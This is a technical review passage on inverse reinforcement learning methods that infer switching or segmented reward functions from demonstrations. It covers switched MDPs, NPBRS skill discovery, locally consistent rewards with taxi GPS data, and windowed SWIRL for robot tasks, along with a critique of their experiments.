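The stretches in the car experiment were continuous because the data were clear, and nothing in the model would have kept them together otherwise. In 2014, Amit Surana and Kunal Srivastava built the order of the steps into the model. Surana and Tannenbaum (2015) describe the result, which they call a switched Markov decision process, in *Vision-Based Autonomous Sensor-Tasking in Uncertain Adversarial Environments*, a report to the US Air Force on automated surveillance.

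The agent has several modes, each with its own reward function. It switches between them according to a table of probabilities, as in the hidden Markov model described earlier, and at each step chooses an action that suits its current mode's reward function.

The number of modes is unknown, so the table has no fixed size. Surana and Srivastava used a prior called the sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process. It draws an overall share for each of an unlimited number of modes, then draws each row of the table as a random variation on those shares. Because all the rows share the same modes, the agent can return to an earlier one. "Sticky" means that each row gives extra weight to staying in the current mode. For example, if a mode's overall share is 0.2, the shares have a total weight of 10, and staying has an extra weight of 90, the average probability of staying in that mode is (10 × 0.2 + 90)/100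 = 0.92.

To infer the modes and their rewards, they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes Gibbs sampling.

The test used a simulated town where agents moved north, south, east or west between buildings. Each reward was a weighted sum of four functions, one that penalized walking into buildings and three that were high near destinations A, B and C. The demonstrators switched between heading for A, B and C, and tended to keep going to B once they had chosen it. In a run of 5,000 iterations, the method found three clusters of reward weights, one for each destination, and its inferred modes came close to the true ones. Ordinary Bayesian IRL, which has a single reward, got stuck at random weights because no single set of weights explained the paths well.

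Surana and Tannenbaum also used the models to predict where a new agent would go as it moved. They call the agent's switching "deceptive" because it misleads an observer who expects a single goal. The switching model recognized the pattern early and predicted the later path, while the single-reward model's predictions kept changing.

A method with one reward was bound to struggle with this test. Surana and Tannenbaum don't report a comparison with BNIRL, which would have shown how much the switching table adds. The three destinations were also built into the reward functions, so the method only had to infer which of them mattered at each moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) still uses a similar general structure, applying it to animals and letting the rewards depend on history.

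### Skills shared between demonstrations

A single switching table suits demonstrations that all switch in the same way. But someone with recordings of a robot making tea and making coffee may want to recognize that both tasks include filling a cup, even though the rest differs. *Nonparametric bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning* (Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris, 2015) presents a method for this, nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation (NPBRS). It defines a skill by its reward, because we can catch a ball with many different movements and still call it the same skill.

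Ranchod (2017), in *Skill Discovery from Multiple Related Demonstrators*, gives a fuller account of the model. It assumes that the demonstrations arise as follows:

1. A prior called a beta process gives each of an unlimited number of skills a probability ωₖ of appearing in a demonstration.
2. Demonstration i includes skill k with probability ωₖ, which gives it a list of available skills.
3. Each demonstration gets its own table of switching probabilities, with zeros for skills not on its list and extra weight for continuing the present skill.
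4. At each step, the agent draws a skill from the table and follows the Boltzmann policy for that skill's reward.

If a demonstration includes three skills, each with weight 1, and the current skill gets an extra weight of 18, the average probability of continuing with it is 19/21, or about 90%. Another demonstration can use a different selection of the same skills and switch more often.

The first three steps come from the beta process hidden Markov model, which researchers had used to divide human movement into segments. In that model, each hidden label stood for a linear rule that predicted the next observation from the previous ones. Ranchod and colleagues replaced these rules with reward functions.

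They found the rewards with maximum entropy IRL, which makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The reward is a weighted sum of state features, and the method chooses weights so that the expected feature totals match those in the demonstrations. Unlike a subgoal, such a reward can penalize places to avoid.

Inference starts by assigning every step to one skill and running IRL on all the steps. The sampler then proposes a "birth", in which a new skill takes over part of one demonstration. It runs IRL separately on each skill's steps, moves each step to the skill that better explains its action, and runs IRL again. The sampler accepts the new arrangement if it explains the data better, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that falls as the explanation gets worse. It can also propose removing, splitting or merging skills, and it resamples the sequence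 of skills with a variant of the forward and backward passes used in Baum-Welch. The method takes a lot of computation because it repeats IRL for every proposal.

### Two obstacle courses

Ranchod and colleagues tested NPBRS on two simulated tasks, each with 16 demonstrations. In the first, a car drove faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway. The task had three possible rewards: hitting as many cars as possible, avoiding collisions while keeping to the right lane, or avoiding collisions while keeping to the left lane. The demonstrator had a 2% chance of switching rewards at each of 500 steps. In the second, a quadcopter flew along a corridor of hoops and switched between flying through them, avoiding them near the ceiling, and avoiding them near the floor.

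The methods compared used the same switching model and sampler, and differed only in what each segment could contain. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of using a full reward function instead of a subgoal, but its subgoal method was not BNIRL itself. The figures are averages over ten runs. Reward and switches are given per demonstration, and reward is measured for the learned skills under the demonstrator's true rewards.

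| | Demonstrator | NPBRS | Subgoals | One reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: reward | 39,093 | 37,832 | −5,660 | −14,453 |
| Highway: switches | 7.1 | 9.2 | 45.1 | 0 |
| Highway: skills | 3 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Quadcopter: reward | 82,616 | 79,501 | −30,045 | 139 |
| Quadcopter: switches | 6.8 | 9.5 | 89.0 | 0 |
| Quadcopter: skills | 3 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 1 |

NPBRS earned 97% of the demonstrator's reward on the highway and 96% in the corridor. Subgoals did worse in the corridor than a single reward for everything. But the tasks suited subgoals poorly, because the cars and hoops appeared at random and no agent could plan to reach a state that included a particular arrangement of hoops. Ranchod warns against concluding that subgoals fail in more suitable tasks.

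NPBRS was less accurate about the number of skills. It found about eight where the driver had three, mostly because it split a true skill into several versions. Different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so the sampler can give two stretches of the same skill different rewards without making either stretch less probable. The splits do little harm if a robot only has to imitate the behaviour, but the number of rewards would greatly overstate how many aims the driver had.

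As with BNIRL, the boundaries were uncertain where two skills called for the same action. Ranchod expects this to get worse with a large collection of similar skills. As in the BNIRL tests, the method was scored on the same demonstrations it learned from, and here the scores also depend on how the method divided those demonstrations.

NPBRS originally required a model of how actions change the state. Ranchod's thesis uses decision trees to learn this model from the demonstrations instead. In the highway task, demonstrations that mixed all three skills gave a better model than demonstrations of any one skill, because they covered more situations. The model predicted the complete next state correctly about 80% of the time and each part of it about 96% of the time. In the same experiment, NPBRS scored 35,418 with the learned model and 37,554 with the true model.

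Ranchod also extended the method to continuous states and tested it on a simulated boat and a simulated robot arm that carried two objects to a marked place. Ranchod reports that the method recovered useful skills in a final experiment with CHAMP, a physical robot that made drinks.

### From segments to options

To reuse a skill, a robot needs a policy for it and has to know when to start and stop. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues, 2020) added start and stop conditions to NPBRS. It collected the first and last states of each skill's segments and fitted a one-class support vector machine to each set. This method finds the smallest boundary that contains most of the examples, so it doesn't need examples of states where a skill should not start or stop. The skill becomes an option that can start inside the boundary around the first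 states and stops inside the boundary around the last states.

Cockcroft and colleagues tested this on a standard grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Although they describe the demonstrations as human, a learning algorithm generated all 5,000 of them, each with a random start and goal. After an hour of sampling, NPBRS had found four skills. They discarded segments with rare end states, and the resulting options took the agent from one hallway to another.

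Agents with these options learned to reach two new goals in fewer steps than agents with only single moves. They learned almost as fast as agents with handmade options for leaving each room, and were slower only in the first few episodes, because the learned options could start only along the paths between hallways. The comparison doesn't count the work of producing 5,000 demonstrations in the same building.

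Each demonstrator had one goal throughout, with a reward of 10 there and −1 everywhere else, including the hallways, so a single reward function would have explained each demonstration. The method divided the demonstrations at the hallways because thousands of journeys to different goals shared the same stretches, and discarding rare end states probably removed many of the actual goals. The options are useful because they describe the building well, but for the same reason they are poor evidence of what any demonstrator wanted.

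In *Progressive skill extraction with a curriculum of tasks*, Mawjee (2020) extended this by running NPBRS repeatedly on a series of related tasks. Each round refined the options so that they worked across more tasks. Mawjee also changed NPBRS to stop it from recovering duplicate skills, the fault that had made it find eight skills instead of three. In a simulated benchmark, an agent with options from a well-designed series of tasks learned the target task from about 71% fewer samples.

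## 2015: Switching between locally consistent reward functions

In the switching models of Surana and Srivastava and of Ranchod and colleagues, the agent is equally likely to switch rewards wherever it is, so a shopper who has just reached the bakery is no more likely to switch goals than one halfway down the street. Nguyen and colleagues let the switching probability depend on the state. With four rewards, their model can describe the round trip at the crossroads, because it can switch to the next reward when the agent reaches its goal and keep the current reward at the junction.

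Each reward function in this model explains a segment of the trajectory and can be active in any state, though the chance of switching to another depends on the state. Ng and Russell had asked for something slightly different, namely reward functions for specific regions of state space.

### Two sets of features

The model has a fixed number of reward functions. Each is a weighted sum of state features, r(s) = θ · φ(s), where φ(s) is the vector of features of state s and θ is that function's vector of weights. The agent follows a Boltzmann policy for whichever reward function is active.

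A second list of features, x, governs switching. These features can vary over time, and the agent may learn them only on arrival. In the lunch example, the toll would be one of them, because the driver learns that it is in operation on reaching the highway.

Nguyen and colleagues turn x into a probability with a generalized linear model, which takes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a fixed formula. They choose one reward as a reference. The probability of moving from reward r to any other reward r′ is

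P(r → r′ | x) = exp(ω_rr′ · x) / (1 + Σₖ exp(ω_rk · x))

where ω_rr′ is a list of weights for that pair, and the sum runs over every reward k except the reference. The reference reward takes the remaining probability. The formula also covers staying with the same reward, when r′ and r are equal.

In grid world B, one of the test environments, for example, an agent in a five-by-five grid wants either to reach a destination or to return to its starting point, and some cells contain barriers. The switching features are (1, 1) at a barrier and (0, 1) elsewhere, so the second feature is constant. Returning is the reference reward. The weights are (−11, 12) for an agent heading for the destination and (13, −12) for one on its way back.

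| Present reward | Cell | Score | Probability of heading for the destination next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Barrier | −11 + 12 = 1 | 0.731 |
| Destination | Open | 12 | 0.999994 |
| Return | Barrier | 13 − 12 = 1 | 0.731 |
| Return | Open | −12 | 0.000006 |

With a score of 1, the probability of heading for the destination is e/(1 + e), or 0.731. An agent heading there gives up at a barrier with probability 0.269, but in an open cell it gives up only about once in 163,000 steps. The two barrier rows are identical, so an agent that has turned back will head for the destination again with probability 0.731 at the next barrier. This is a strange way to react to obstacles, but it produces plenty of switches for a test.

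The agent also doesn't foresee switching reward functions. The model computes each reward function's policy separately, as if the agent would keep that reward forever. The agent would therefore go straight through barriers that might make it give up, even though knowing this would give it a reason to go around them. Nguyen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that nobody can plan with features they can only observe on arrival.

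If the switching features were not recorded, the model uses a separate table of switching probabilities for each state in the demonstrations. With two rewards and 193 states, as in the taxi study described below, a full set of tables would have 386 free probabilities. The generalized linear model has four weights in that study, and they also apply to states that no demonstration visited.

### Fitting the model term by term

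The agent starts in some state with some reward. In each state, including the first, it may switch to another reward before it acts. The log-probability of a trajectory and its hidden rewards is therefore a sum of five parts:

log P = log P(s₁) + log P(r₀) + Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, rₜ) + Σ log P(rₜ₋₁ → rₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The E-step uses the two passes of Baum-Welch to find the probability that each reward was active at each step and the probability of each pair of successive rewards. The M-step then increases the average of the sum under these probabilities. The unknowns separate, so the M-step can update them one part at a time.

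The best estimate of the probability of starting in a given state is the share of trajectories that start there. This estimate does not depend on the hidden rewards, so the algorithm computes it only once.

*Initial reward.* For each reward, the algorithm averages over all trajectories the probability that this reward was active at the start.

Learning the weights of each reward function is ordinary IRL, except that each demonstration step counts in proportion to the probability that the reward function was active. No formula gives the best weights directly, so the algorithm improves them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the log-probability fastest. Recomputing the action values after each change takes most of the running time.

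The gradient exists only if the policy changes smoothly with the weights, so Nguyen and colleagues borrowed a method from Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. To compute the next state's value, the algorithm averages the values of all actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities, instead of taking the value of the best action. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues left open whether this calculation converges, and stopped theirs after 100 rounds.

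Without switching features, the estimated switching probability is a ratio of expected counts. If the expected number of arrivals at a cell under reward function r is 40, and the expected number of switches there from r to r′ is 28, the estimated probability of that switch is 0.7. With switching features, the algorithm finds the weights ω by gradient ascent.

The last part contains only the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which are assumed to be known and so don't need to be fitted.

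### Finding the cuts

Once EM has finished, the Viterbi algorithm divides each trajectory into segments. For every step and every reward, it stores the probability of the most likely sequence of rewards ending in that reward. To compute the values for the next step, it multiplies each stored value by the probability of switching to the new reward in the current state, keeps the largest product, and multiplies that by the probability of the recorded action. At the end, it picks the reward with the highest value and traces its choices back to the start.

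Suppose an agent in grid world B makes two moves towards the destination, the second from a barrier cell, and then two moves back through open cells. The two rewards are equally likely at the start. A move has probability 0.9 under the reward that favours it and 0.05 under the other.

| Step | Cell | Move | Best sequence ending in "destination" | Best sequence ending in "return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
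| 1 | Open | Towards destination | 0.45 | 0.025 |
| 2 | Barrier | Towards destination | 0.296 | 0.0061 |
| 3 | Open | Back | 0.0148 | 0.0054 |
| 4 | Open | Back | 0.0007 | 0.0049 |

After three steps, the best explanation is that the agent wanted the destination throughout and made one mistake. After the fourth, it is that the agent gave up at the barrier, even though its move from there was still towards the destination. A change of reward at step 3, when the agent turned round, would explain all four moves, but a change in an open cell is so improbable that the algorithm treats the second move as a mistake instead. The position of a cut can therefore depend as much on the switching features as on the agent's moves.

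### Two grid worlds

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with the EM clustering of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which is the new model with switching turned off, so the comparison isolates the effect of switching within a trajectory. They scored each method by the average log-likelihood of all the trajectories in the dataset, including those used for fitting.

Grid world A was a five-by-five map of land, water and obstacles, in which a move succeeded 85% of the time. One reward favoured land and the destination, with weights of 20 and 30, and the other favoured water and the destination with the same weights. The simulated expert could switch rewards in only two cells, where it changed from the land reward to the water reward with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.5. The switching features were not available, so the method had to estimate a separate table of switching probabilities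 for each cell.

It scored much better than clustering and came close to the score of the true model, especially with more trajectories. Some of its switching probabilities were poor because few trajectories reached the relevant cell with the relevant reward, but for the same reason these errors hardly affected the score. They would matter more to someone who wanted to know why the agent switched, not just where it would go.

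Grid world B tested whether the model could predict switching at a location absent from its training data. Nguyen and colleagues removed every trajectory that passed through one of the barrier cells and fitted the model to other trajectories. The switching probabilities it predicted for that cell were very close to the true ones. The method again beat clustering and scored about as well as the true model.

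Four weights learned elsewhere were enough for the prediction because the missing cell had the same switching features as the other barriers, and the simulated expert reacted to all barriers in the same way. The test shows that the method can find those weights, but it didn't cover the case where the agent cares about something at the missing cell that the features leave out.

Both experts also had exactly two rewards and switched between them as the model assumes. BNIRL had dropped the assumption of a single reward per trajectory in 2012, and Surana and Srivastava dropped it in 2014, but Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that existing methods made it. They neither cite these two methods nor test against them, so their experiments show that switching works better than not switching, but not whether it helps to make the switching depend on the state.

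### Fifty-nine taxis

The third dataset consisted of GPS records from a Singapore taxi company for 59 taxis that had all driven from the same origin to the same destination. Nguyen and colleagues matched the records to a network of 193 road segments, which served as the states. Six features indicated which of six named roads a segment belonged to, if any, and a seventh gave its shortest distance to the destination. The switching features were the taxi's speed and a constant. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that all the drivers shared two reward functions and one rule for switching between them.

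The first reward had weights of −49 on distance from the destination and 35.7 on Jalan Bukit Merah, the road on the shortest route. Nguyen and colleagues interpreted it as an intention to drive directly to the destination. The second had its largest weights on Depot Road (30.5) and Jalan Bukit Merah (23.7), which they interpreted as an intention to detour to one of those roads. Clustering whole trips found two rewards that both resembled the first, so the second appeared only when the model allowed drivers to switch rewards during a trip.

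A driver with the direct reward was very unlikely to switch at any speed. A driver with the detour reward tended to keep it when driving slowly and switch to the direct reward when driving fast. Most switches were therefore from detour to direct, the opposite of the switch in the lunch example.

Nguyen and colleagues show the most probable segmentation of one trip. The driver starts with the detour reward on a slip road leaving the expressway, then turns into Alexandra Road to detour to Depot Road. The label changes to the direct reward at that turn and stays the same along Depot Road, Henderson Road and Jalan Bukit Merah to the destination, so the whole detour through Depot Road is labelled "direct".

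They attribute the switch to speed, since the slip road was uphill and slow and the next road was flat and faster. This agrees with the fitted probabilities but casts doubt on the names they gave the rewards. If the names were accurate, the detour to Depot Road should have come under the detour reward. As in the worked example above, the switching features may have determined where the cut went.

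Speed may also be a proxy for another variable. All the trips began at the same place, so if most of them began slowly, low speed would just mark the start of a trip. A model that used position or elapsed time as a switching feature might have fitted as well, and nobody asked the drivers what they had intended. The study is decent evidence that one reward function per trip doesn't fully explain the driving, but much weaker evidence that drivers changed their minds because of their speed.

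### The reviewers' objections

The conference published four anonymous reviews of the paper and the authors' reply. Several reviewers doubted that the problem needed such an elaborate model. One asked why taxi speed could not be a feature of a single reward. Nguyen and colleagues answered that drivers discover the speed on a road only by driving along it, so they cannot use it to plan a route. The reviewer accepted this. The answer is a good one for unexpected jams, but taxi drivers know which roads are usually slow, and a single reward that included typical speeds would have been a fair baseline.

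Another reviewer proposed adding the index of the current reward to the state. Because the index is hidden, this would produce a partially observable Markov decision process, which models an agent that cannot see its full state. IRL methods for such agents already existed. Nguyen and colleagues replied that those methods need a model of how the hidden part of the state affects what the agent sees, and that nobody could specify or learn this observation model here.

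The agent knows which reward function it is following, even though the observer does not, so a theory of agents that are unsure of their own state does not fit. If the reward function's index were added to the state, the observer would still have to infer the index at every step and learn a reward for each of its values. The change would also alter the agent's behaviour, because an agent planning in the enlarged state would take its future switches into account.

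A third reviewer mainly complained that the grid worlds had too few state features, so a single reward was bound to do badly. Nguyen and colleagues agreed that more features would sometimes make one reward enough, but said they had designed the experiments for cases where this was impossible. They were right about the grid worlds, because the expert could cross the same cell in opposite directions, as on the round trip, and extra features of the cell would not help.

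In the taxi data, the only real dataset, six road names and a distance describe the 193 road segments only coarsely. Clustering with a separate weight for each segment might have explained many of the routes without any switching, though it could also have overfitted the 59 trips. Nguyen and colleagues didn't try it, so the objection stands for this dataset.

The fourth reviewer wondered whether clustering would perform as well with unlimited data and enough reward functions. The authors rightly said that it would not if the expert switches between reward functions during a trajectory.

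#### What the user has to supply

The user must set the number of reward functions in advance. Nguyen and colleagues said they tried three on the taxi data, found two of them similar, and settled on two. They left a Bayesian method for learning the number to future work, although Surana and Srivastava had already published a switching model that could learn it. Comparing reward weights is also an unreliable way to choose the number, since quite different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

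Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) offer a better defence of fixing the number in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, arguing that it lets researchers choose how finely to divide behaviour, according to their expertise and scientific interest. This is reasonable as long as nobody then reports the chosen number as a finding about the agent.

Two reviewers objected that the method also requires the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. It needs them because the action values depend on them. One reviewer mistakenly blamed the Viterbi algorithm, but the probability of moving from one recorded state to the next is the same under every reward, so it cancels when the algorithm compares sequences.

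In reply, Nguyen and colleagues said they could estimate the dynamics by counting how often each action led to each next state, or by fitting a logistic model to maximize the last part of the log-probability. Counting works for actions the experts often took. But the action values also depend on what would have happened after actions the experts avoided, and the record may contain no examples of those. A logistic model can fill these gaps only if its features allow it to generalize.

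Fitting the dynamics model alone also wastes information, because an expert's choices reveal something about where they thought each action would lead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) estimates rewards and dynamics together. Zhu and colleagues' method has a variant that needs no dynamics model. The problem hardly arises for the taxis, because a driver who chooses to turn into the next road gets there.

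A reviewer also asked whether recomputing the action values for every gradient step would be too slow in large problems. The authors suggested linearly solvable decision processes, a special class with a faster solution. They had not used this class in the 2015 method, and their paper lists it as future work, so Zhu and colleagues are wrong to describe the method as restricted to linearly solvable environments. The authors also replied that the method's running time grows in proportion to the number of rewards, because each reward needs its own action values.

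#### Local optima

When two reviewers asked about local optima, Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that they had encountered the problem. To reduce it, they started EM from 15 random points (20 in the published paper) and kept the best result. This is a standard precaution and, judging by the grid-world scores, seems to have been enough for two rewards and a handful of weights. It gives no guarantee for larger problems, and EM had already had similar trouble in Choi and Kim's highway test.

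Their way of choosing the best run is also biased towards clear-cut segmentations, even if the agent's behaviour was ambiguous. They compared runs by the quantity that EM increases in the M-step, which at convergence equals the log-likelihood minus the entropy of the hidden labels, a measure of how uncertain those labels are. A run with a log-likelihood of −90 and an entropy of 10 scores −100, so it ranks below a run with a log-likelihood of −95 and an entropy of zero, even though the first run explains the data better.

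Choosing EM's starting point more carefully may help. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) groups the demonstrations by their features and starts EM from those groups. But they designed this for clustering whole demonstrations, so a demonstration that switches reward functions halfway would need to be cut before its parts could be grouped.

#### Is log-likelihood the right score?

One reviewer pointed out that the experiments judged the method by the same quantity it was built to maximize. The reviewer would have preferred a measure of the value achieved by policies from the learned rewards. Nguyen and colleagues answered that measuring value requires the true rewards, which are often unavailable for real data.

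The answer holds for the taxis but not for the grid worlds, where they chose the true rewards and could have measured the loss in value. This omission is more serious because they scored the models on training data. Clustering is a special case of their model, so the full model should fit the training trajectories at least as well unless EM gets stuck. When they fitted the model to all 59 taxi trips, they had no unseen trips left to test it on. Their results with fewer training trips are more informative, but those scores still mix seen and unseen trips.

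Even on unseen data, better prediction does not always mean a more accurate reward. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* includes a test on a similar grid with barriers, in which the agent grows more frustrated until it gives up. Two methods with two rewards predicted the agent's moves better than a method with one. But the one-reward method had a slightly smaller error in the value of the goal reward, 2.06 against 2.40 and 2.51. Its error on the reward for giving up was larger, 6.74 against 5.60 and 6.12.

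The reviewer who proposed enlarging the state also wanted assurance that people could interpret the learned rewards, since the method seemed better suited to analysing behaviour than to control. Nguyen and colleagues replied that the model could recommend routes to drivers, that its weights express preferences over features, and that the Viterbi algorithm shows where to look for the causes of a switch. The weights are easy to read, but the labels can mislead. The trip through Depot Road shows that a driver can be making a detour while the most probable label is "direct".

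## 2016 to 2019: Rewards for successive windows of a robot task

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to explain past behaviour, but roboticists more often want a reward function to train a robot. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions earn more reward. Learning is slow if the only reward comes at the end of the task. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a surgical robot learning to suture. The final concern is the volume of the scar, but the robot learns more easily if it gets a reward for each good stitch.

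Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning (HIRL) derives intermediate rewards from a few demonstrations. The same team developed it into sequential windowed inverse reinforcement learning (SWIRL), which they published in 2016 and extended in 2019. Krishnan's Berkeley dissertation, *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning For Robotics and Data Science*, describes SWIRL as approximating one long decision process by a series of shorter ones with smooth quadratic costs.

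In windowed SWIRL, a task is an ordered list of local rewards, each paired with a transition region. The robot collects the first local reward until it enters the first transition region, then the second until it enters the second region, and so on. It succeeds if it enters every region in order before time runs out. The method finds the regions, fits a reward to each segment, then trains the robot using these regions and rewards.

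Ranchod and colleagues had inferred segments and rewards together. Windowed SWIRL finds the segments before inferring rewards, because the features that show where a step ends, such as camera features, may not make sense in a quadratic reward. In *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, Willibald and Lee (2025) contrast this with their approach, which segments demonstrations with IRL and identifies a subgoal by checking whether the actions head towards it.

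### Cutting where the motion changes

The team had already developed a method called transition state clustering to find the segments. It relies on people moving differently when they begin a new step. For each moment in a demonstration, the method takes a short window of recent states and subtracts the window's first state from each one, which leaves only the movement. It then sorts the windows into types of movement by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and marks a candidate change point wherever the most probable type changes.

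On the round trip at the crossroads, a window recorded while the agent walks north looks the same on any street. The agent turns back at the bakery, the school and the shop, and turns left on each of its four passes through the junction. All seven turns are candidate change points, but the agent's aim changes only where it turns back.

The method then groups candidates from all the demonstrations that are close together in both state and time. It uses another Gaussian mixture, this time with a Dirichlet process prior, which leaves the number of groups open, as the CRP does. Including time puts the four turns at the junction into four separate groups. Each group has a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much its members vary in each direction. These define an ellipsoid:

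(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ≤ z

The number z sets its size, and the ellipsoid becomes a transition region.

Finally, windowed SWIRL keeps only the groups that contain a change point from every demonstration. This removes accidents such as a pause or a slip. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021), a review, notes that transition state clustering assumes a partly consistent order of actions across demonstrations. Windowed SWIRL makes the stronger assumption that every demonstration succeeds and visits the same regions in the same order.

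The rule can also delete a real step. If the method has an independent 95% chance of detecting a change point in each demonstration, it has a 77% chance of detecting that point in all of five demonstrations, but only a 46% chance in all of fifteen. Extra demonstrations can therefore make the segmentation worse.

In *Transition State Clustering*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues tested the clustering on 67 recordings of surgical needle passing and suturing. It found 83% of the transitions that human experts had marked in needle passing and 73% in suturing. It had some help from hand labels of when the robot grasped the needle and when the needle penetrated. The percentages don't count false alarms, so we can't tell from them whether the method cut the recordings too often. Researchers have kept building on the clustering, as in *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical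 robot assistance* (2024).

HIRL divided demonstrations into too many steps in a simulated pinball game, where the player tilts a table to roll a ball past obstacles. Every bounce changes the ball's motion, so HIRL treated every bounce as the end of a step. Krishnan and colleagues built this game as a counter-example. A learner with HIRL's rewards accumulated less total reward during training than one with a single IRL reward, although its best result was higher (0.72 against 0.42).

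### A quadratic reward for each segment

The local reward for segment i is

Rᵢ(s) = −(s − μᵢ)ᵀ Cᵢ (s − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the centre of the next transition region and the matrix Cᵢ determines how much each feature of the state matters. The reward is zero at the centre and becomes more negative with distance, so it guides the robot at every step. With a BNIRL subgoal, a robot learning by trial would get no such guidance and would have to find the target by luck.

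If Cᵢ is the identity matrix, the cost is the ordinary squared distance, which weights all features equally even though the demonstrator may have been more careful about some than others. To account for this, Windowed SWIRL can instead set Cᵢ to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the states in the segment, which gives a large weight to features that varied little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, their weights are 100 and 1, so an error of 0.5 adds 25 to the cost in the first feature and 0.25 in the second.

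The published formula sums products of the raw states without subtracting their mean, so it matches this description only if the states are centred beforehand. Otherwise, a feature that stayed at 10 throughout the segment would get a small weight instead of a very large one.

The covariance needs only the recorded states. The team hopes this will let robots learn from videos of people, which don't record the commands a robot would need.

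If the actions are available, windowed SWIRL can instead run maximum entropy IRL on each segment. A quadratic reward is a weighted sum of products of pairs of features, so the standard algorithm can find the weights. The algorithm also needs a model of how actions change the state, which the team estimated by counting transitions in discrete problems and by fitting a linear model to each segment in continuous ones.

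The two versions can seem to work equally well on a robot, but their rewards mean different things. IRL infers a reward that would explain why an agent behaved this way when it could have behaved otherwise, while the covariance only describes how the agent behaved. Suppose a speed limiter keeps a car at 30 km/h throughout a segment. The speed hardly varies, so the covariance version gives speed a large weight, as if the driver cared a great deal about it. Maximum entropy IRL only matches the driver's average features, and the speed would match whatever its weight was, so the data would give no reason to raise that weight.

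The team accepts that the covariance version is not a true IRL algorithm and that its rewards may encode some of the dynamics. They still found it very competitive with the other version for training robots.

### An index of progress

HIRL's simplest test was a grid with two goals, called 0 and 1, on either side of a narrow passage. The agent could collect the reward at 1 only if it had already been to 0. The right direction in the passage therefore depended on whether the agent had been to 0, which couldn't be determined from its position. The junction in the round trip poses the same problem.

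Krishnan and colleagues trained the agent by Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s,a) of each action a in each state s. After every move, the algorithm shifts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best action in the new state. When the state included only the agent's position, the estimates for the passage combined values from both stages of the task, and the agent never learned to collect both rewards reliably.

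Adding a progress index v to the state makes the task a Markov decision process again. The index is the number of transition regions the agent has reached in order. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state s′ depends only on s and a. The index rises by one if s′ lies in the next region and otherwise stays the same. The reward depends on the state and on v, which selects the local reward. Nothing else about the past affects the next state, the index or the reward.

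Using k segments multiplies the number of states by k. The round trip has four segments, so the agent needs four copies of the map. Recording the whole history would take far more states, since an agent with four possible moves has about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. The three yes-or-no flags described earlier multiplied the number of states by eight because the visits could happen in any order. If the order is fixed, only four of the eight combinations can occur.

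This saving depends on the assumption that arrival in a region is the only part of the past that matters. An agent that sometimes visits the shop before the school needs a memory that can branch. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) use a reward machine, a small automaton whose current node records progress and whose links may branch or loop. They combine this node with the agent's state in the same way, so the progress index is a reward machine whose nodes form a single line.

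Shehab and colleagues also infer the machine from behaviour, but they use differences in action rather than changes in movement. If an agent acts differently in the same state after two different histories, the histories must have led to different nodes. At the junction, the agent turns west after leaving home and north after leaving the bakery, so one node can't cover both. But they point out that several machines can make the same behaviour optimal, so even perfect knowledge of how the agent acts after every history would not identify a unique machine.

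HIRL and windowed SWIRL use the index differently. HIRL's reward is θ_f · f(s,a) + θ_s · v, where f lists the features and v lists the subgoals reached. As printed, the feature weights θ_f are the same throughout the task and v is constant within a segment, so the local rewards differ only by a constant. The agent's incentive to move on is the extra reward for reaching the next subgoal.

Windowed SWIRL gives each segment its own centre and matrix, so it can represent a demonstrator who cares about different things at different stages. However, its published algorithm gives no bonus for entering a region, so a robot can sometimes do better by stopping short of its target. Suppose a robot on a line is one unit from its current target, the next target is ten units further on, and the penalty at each step is the squared distance to the current target. Waiting adds a penalty of 1 per step. Once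 the robot reaches the first target, the penalty is measured from the next one, and the ten-unit walk adds 9² + 8² + … + 1² = 285. With fewer than 285 steps left, the robot does better by never reaching the first target.

The team doesn't report any robot stalling in this way. Their robots may have avoided it because they began Q-learning with an initial policy for each segment. The team trained these policies with behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state.

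### Parking with few demonstrations

The team's main simulated task was parallel parking between two obstacles five metres apart. The car could change its speed and heading in small increments, and random errors sometimes disturbed its steering. It received a reward of 1 for stopping in the right place at roughly the right angle, and nothing if it hit an obstacle or took more than 200 steps.

A motion-planning program supplied five demonstrations. Windowed SWIRL found two intermediate regions, one where the car had pulled into position and one where it had turned to the correct angle for reversing. The planner had only one goal, the parking space, so these regions describe its route rather than a series of aims. The same was true of the hallways that Cockcroft and colleagues found.

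The other task used the acrobot, a two-link arm that hangs like a pendulum. Its motors are too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing back and forth to raise its tip above the horizontal.

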